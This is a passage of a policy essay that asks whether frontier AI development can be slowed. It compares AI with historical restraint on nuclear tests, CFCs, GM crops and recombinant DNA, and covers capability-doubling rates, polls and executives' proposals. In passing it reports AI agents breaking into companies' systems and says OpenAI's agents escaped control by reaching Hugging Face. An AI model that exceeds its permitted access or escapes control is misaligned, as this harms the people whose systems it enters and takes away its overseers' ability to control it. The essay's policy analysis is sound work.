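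Frontier AI has the lowest total, but its two zeros matter more than the sum. It is the only case in the table that combines a great deal of money with military rivalry. The test ban had to overcome military rivalry, but nobody was making money from atmospheric tests. CFCs, GM crops and power stations had industries behind them but little military value.

### Why AI gets these scores

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Monsanto's entire market value in the late 1990s was a little over $25 billion, according to Harrison. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% and Nvidia 9.3% in one day after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors may have had other worries,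 but many evidently expected limits on AI to be expensive.

The score for rivalry is also 0. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Trump described the idea as a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy. European governments said halting AI was not an option.

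The number of actors in frontier AI is only partly favorable. A few companies are easier to bring to an agreement than thousands, but they compete closely. Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Theft could also add actors, because a thief who copied a finished model could run it without training one. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers partly for this reason.

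AI agents have caused visible harm by breaking into companies' systems, but nobody has died in those incidents. Many people worry more about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV cites, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. This worry may build support for regulation, but the resulting rules might address layoffs and not cover the most dangerous research.

Inspectors could count chips but would struggle to check research, so compliance also gets a 1. Congress is negotiating over a proposal to track Nvidia's AI chips abroad, which could become part of this year's defence bill. Its supporters want to tighten export controls, but the tracking records would also help inspectors if the United States and China ever agreed on a treaty.

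If nobody trained stronger models, customers could keep using today's, but developers would have nothing comparable to sell in place of the next one. The availability of a substitute therefore does not score a 2.

### How long restraint took

The starting dates below are debatable. Campaigners had criticised GM crops since the 1980s, for example, and researchers warned about AI long before 2023.

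| Case | Organised alarm | Restraint | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | Scientists' warning, December 2024 | US funding ban, July 2026 | Under 2 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 2 |
| GM crops, Europe | Campaign against first shipments, late 1996 | Approvals stop, October 1998 | 2 |
| Atmospheric tests | SANE founded, 1957 | Test ban treaty, 1963 | 6 |
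| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's paper, 1974 | US ban on most sprays, 1978 | 4 |
| | | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Wyhl occupation, 1975 | Phase-out law, 2002 | 27 |
| Frontier AI | Open letter, March 2023 | No binding limit on capability by early December 2026 | Almost 4 so far |

In the quickest cases, only a research funder or a few governments had to act. Agreements between countries took longer, and a lasting limit on frontier AI would probably require such an agreement.

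METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

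The best model in February 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Biologists needed two years to get from their letter to binding guidelines. If AI kept improving for that long, the three rates would give these results:

| Doubling time | Time horizon in early 2028 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 160 hours, or four working weeks |
| 4.2 months | 630 hours, or 16 working weeks |
| 89 days | 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years |

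All three results are far beyond what METR can test. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated recent figures by up to a quarter. A model that can do longer tasks also isn't necessarily more dangerous. But even at the slowest rate, systems in 2028 would be very different from those that a rule written in 2026 was designed for.

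*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Congress moves slowly, and that AI can go from a toy to something like a nation of geniuses in the several years it may take to pass a law. Amodei's company benefits if people think AI is that powerful, but the CFC treaty alone shows how slow governments can be. He also explains that safety advocates at first asked only for transparency laws and chip controls, which would let governments react quickly later, because most policymakers could not yet see a reason for anything stronger.

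### Restraint before deployment

Most successful campaigns opposed technologies already in use. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone marched against nuclear tests, and products containing CFCs were in millions of homes. The main exceptions are the research restrictions on recombinant DNA, mirror life and solar geoengineering.

Restraint on AI may have to begin before a model is released, because a model that could escape human control might do so during training or while its developer was using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face. Harrison accepts that restraint would have to come before deployment and that there might be no warning first. He considers geoengineering the closest parallel in timing, but thinks GM crops may be a better one overall because they had strong commercial backing and no disaster to alert the public.

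Frontier AI falls partly on each side of this divide. The systems people fear most don't exist yet, but hundreds of millions of people use their predecessors, and the revenue pays for the next model.

Waiting for clearer evidence could also make agreement harder. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, greater confidence that somebody can build superintelligence makes racing more attractive. Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. When uncertainty is high (*σ* = 0.2), each should match the other's pause if a catastrophe would be at least about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Halving the uncertainty raises this threshold to 1.6. Better evidence of danger could outweigh this effect, but evidence only that AI is becoming more powerful might not.

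### Whether general-purpose technologies always spread

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, doubts that anyone can hold AI back for long. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he looks at general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy and lead to many other inventions. The Ottoman Empire held out against the printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out most foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. He thinks countries routinely violate modern bans such as the one on chemical weapons. He treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are so hard to build. He concludes that refusing to build AI is not a real option.

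Harrison replies that a technology that eventually spreads can still be delayed long enough to matter. Suleyman's own examples include delays of centuries, while many people who want to pause AI would be delighted with ten years. Harrison also objects to the comparison with printing or the telephone. Those began with individual inventors, whereas a few rich companies are building frontier AI amid rivalry between two powerful states. He prefers to compare AI with technologies driven by similar pressures, and points to restraint on nuclear weapons, reactors, CFCs, GM crops and geoengineering.

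These cases may be a limited guide to AI because they involved less money and strategic value. Harrison concedes that AI is more strategically important than any of his examples, but argues that the pressures to proceed were still large. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and the 2010 extension of German reactors' lives was worth around €73 billion to their owners. Some Swedish politicians thought their country needed a nuclear bomb to be safe.

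He also believed in 2023 that the AI lobby was probably no larger than the biotechnology lobby had been, and warned that this could change, as it since has. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the political fund Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. But the money has not bought as much influence as its donors hoped. The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, then largely withdrew once they saw how voters felt about AI and data centres. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

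Suleyman's argument that AI will spread eventually doesn't show that nobody can delay it now. His sample is also biased, because people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread, so any that were stopped early would be missing from his list. Harrison shows that people have resisted commercial pressure and military pressure, but not that they can resist both at AI's scale. His cases suggest that a delay of some years is possible, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is.

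### The nuclear comparison

Scholars have examined nuclear technology more closely than any other historical parallel. Hatz's review of 43 works doesn't grade their evidence, so the best-supported lessons are mostly those that several authors agree on.

The most optimistic works are about safety rules within one country. They argue that AI developers should have to show that risks are below a preset limit, as reactor owners do, and that an outside regulator with expertise should check. This is consistent with the record of licensing and inspection, at least when the regulator is independent.

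Controlling physical inputs also has some support. Governments monitor uranium because a bomb is hard to make without it, and they could monitor advanced chips for the same reason. Mauricio Baker argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and engineers started developing the methods early.

Secrecy looks less promising. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord concludes that even security of that standard would leave rival AI developers close behind. A company that planned to use a secret lead to do its safety work at the last moment would therefore have very little time.

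The nuclear comparison is most misleading when people use it to propose an IAEA for AI. IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material, but software changes quickly and is easy to copy. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they don't give off radiation. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, whereas a trained model is itself the dangerous part. Scholars also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because most of its uses are civilian.

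Another difference is that Hiroshima had made the danger of the bomb obvious. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have sounded absurd, such as the Baruch Plan. The talks failed, but they suggest that a shock can briefly make governments take radical proposals seriously.

Hatz reasonably argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the comparison breaks down, since it helps to know why an AI version of the IAEA might fail. But she reviewed only works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so they were likely to contain some.

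### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is the president's main argument for speed.

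CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises another September poll as showing that Americans want AI development to slow down but not to end. Yet in a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, a position the institute campaigns for. People may also sincerely hold both views, since they can want better medical software without wanting a machine that outsmarts everyone.

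It is harder to tell how much voters care. HR NEWS reported days before the midterms that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes, though they can take an issue seriously while caring more about another. NBC's exit poll suggests that many did care, but it combined AI with data centres, which are unpopular partly because of electricity bills. Neither party has won these voters' confidence on AI. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

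### Company leaders and the president

In 2023, Harrison thought AI protesters' biggest obstacle was their lack of political allies. They have more potential allies now. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's September call to slow down, and Barack Obama and Kamala Harris have demanded public oversight, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders want to pass an AI law, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

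On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains, internally uses or releases a new frontier model. Authorities could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, which would give people time to study the model.

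Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. That six-week delay is between a fifth and a half of one doubling at the doubling times above. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period and has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

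The heads of rival companies rarely ask for such things, but they are not asking for what PauseAI wants. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a halt or pause impractical and undesirable. Both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic launched two in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too, and that its safety standards remain far too low.

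The companies' motives are probably mixed. A delay hurts Anthropic less if the law makes its competitors wait too, so it has a selfish reason to support regulation. DuPont also had a selfish reason to support the Montreal Protocol, and its support still helped.

The president is the main opponent of an AI slowdown. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after the September call, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies see the companies' concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. His November remarks about guardrails were milder, but he has not proposed a limit. He could veto one, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A law that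 slows AI therefore needs either his consent or many Republican votes, and Republican voters' unease about AI may be the best hope of winning those votes.

### How movements and institutions help or hurt each other

In earlier cases, campaigners usually made a problem hard to ignore, and institutions wrote the rule. Environmentalists sued the EPA over CFCs, and diplomats then designed the trade restrictions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Greenpeace found scientific papers for governments that opposed GM crops, but only the governments could delay approvals. Campaigners sometimes helped with enforcement too, as when a private group found Chinese factories breaking the CFC rules.

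Data-centre protests have made AI a local political issue, and polls show plenty of concern about how fast it is developing. But protesters mostly lack a specific rule that officials could enforce. Amodei's proposals are closer to one, though a movement that adopted them would be campaigning for a law designed by a company it wants to restrain.

Radical movements and institutional reform can also damage each other. Violence at Malville hurt the French anti-nuclear movement, and an attack like the one on Altman's home could make legislators reluctant to associate publicly with AI's critics. Peaceful insiders can provoke a backlash too. Trump spoke of a conspiracy in response to company executives, but his supporters can use that claim against anyone who wants AI development to slow down.

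Weak rules do harm by making people think someone has dealt with the problem. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, the public worried less and the number of tests rose. The White House accord could have a similar effect if voters hear that the companies have accepted outside auditors but don't notice that the accord is voluntary.

A weak first rule can also lead to a stronger one. Scientists kept measuring the ozone layer after the Montreal Protocol, so people could see that halving CFC use was not enough, and countries later agreed to end production. An AI law that required developers to report serious incidents publicly would also keep the danger visible. A federal law that cancelled stronger state rules and required little of developers would be more like the test ban. Amodei says he wants a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further in many areas, while much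 of the industry has lobbied for a single national standard.
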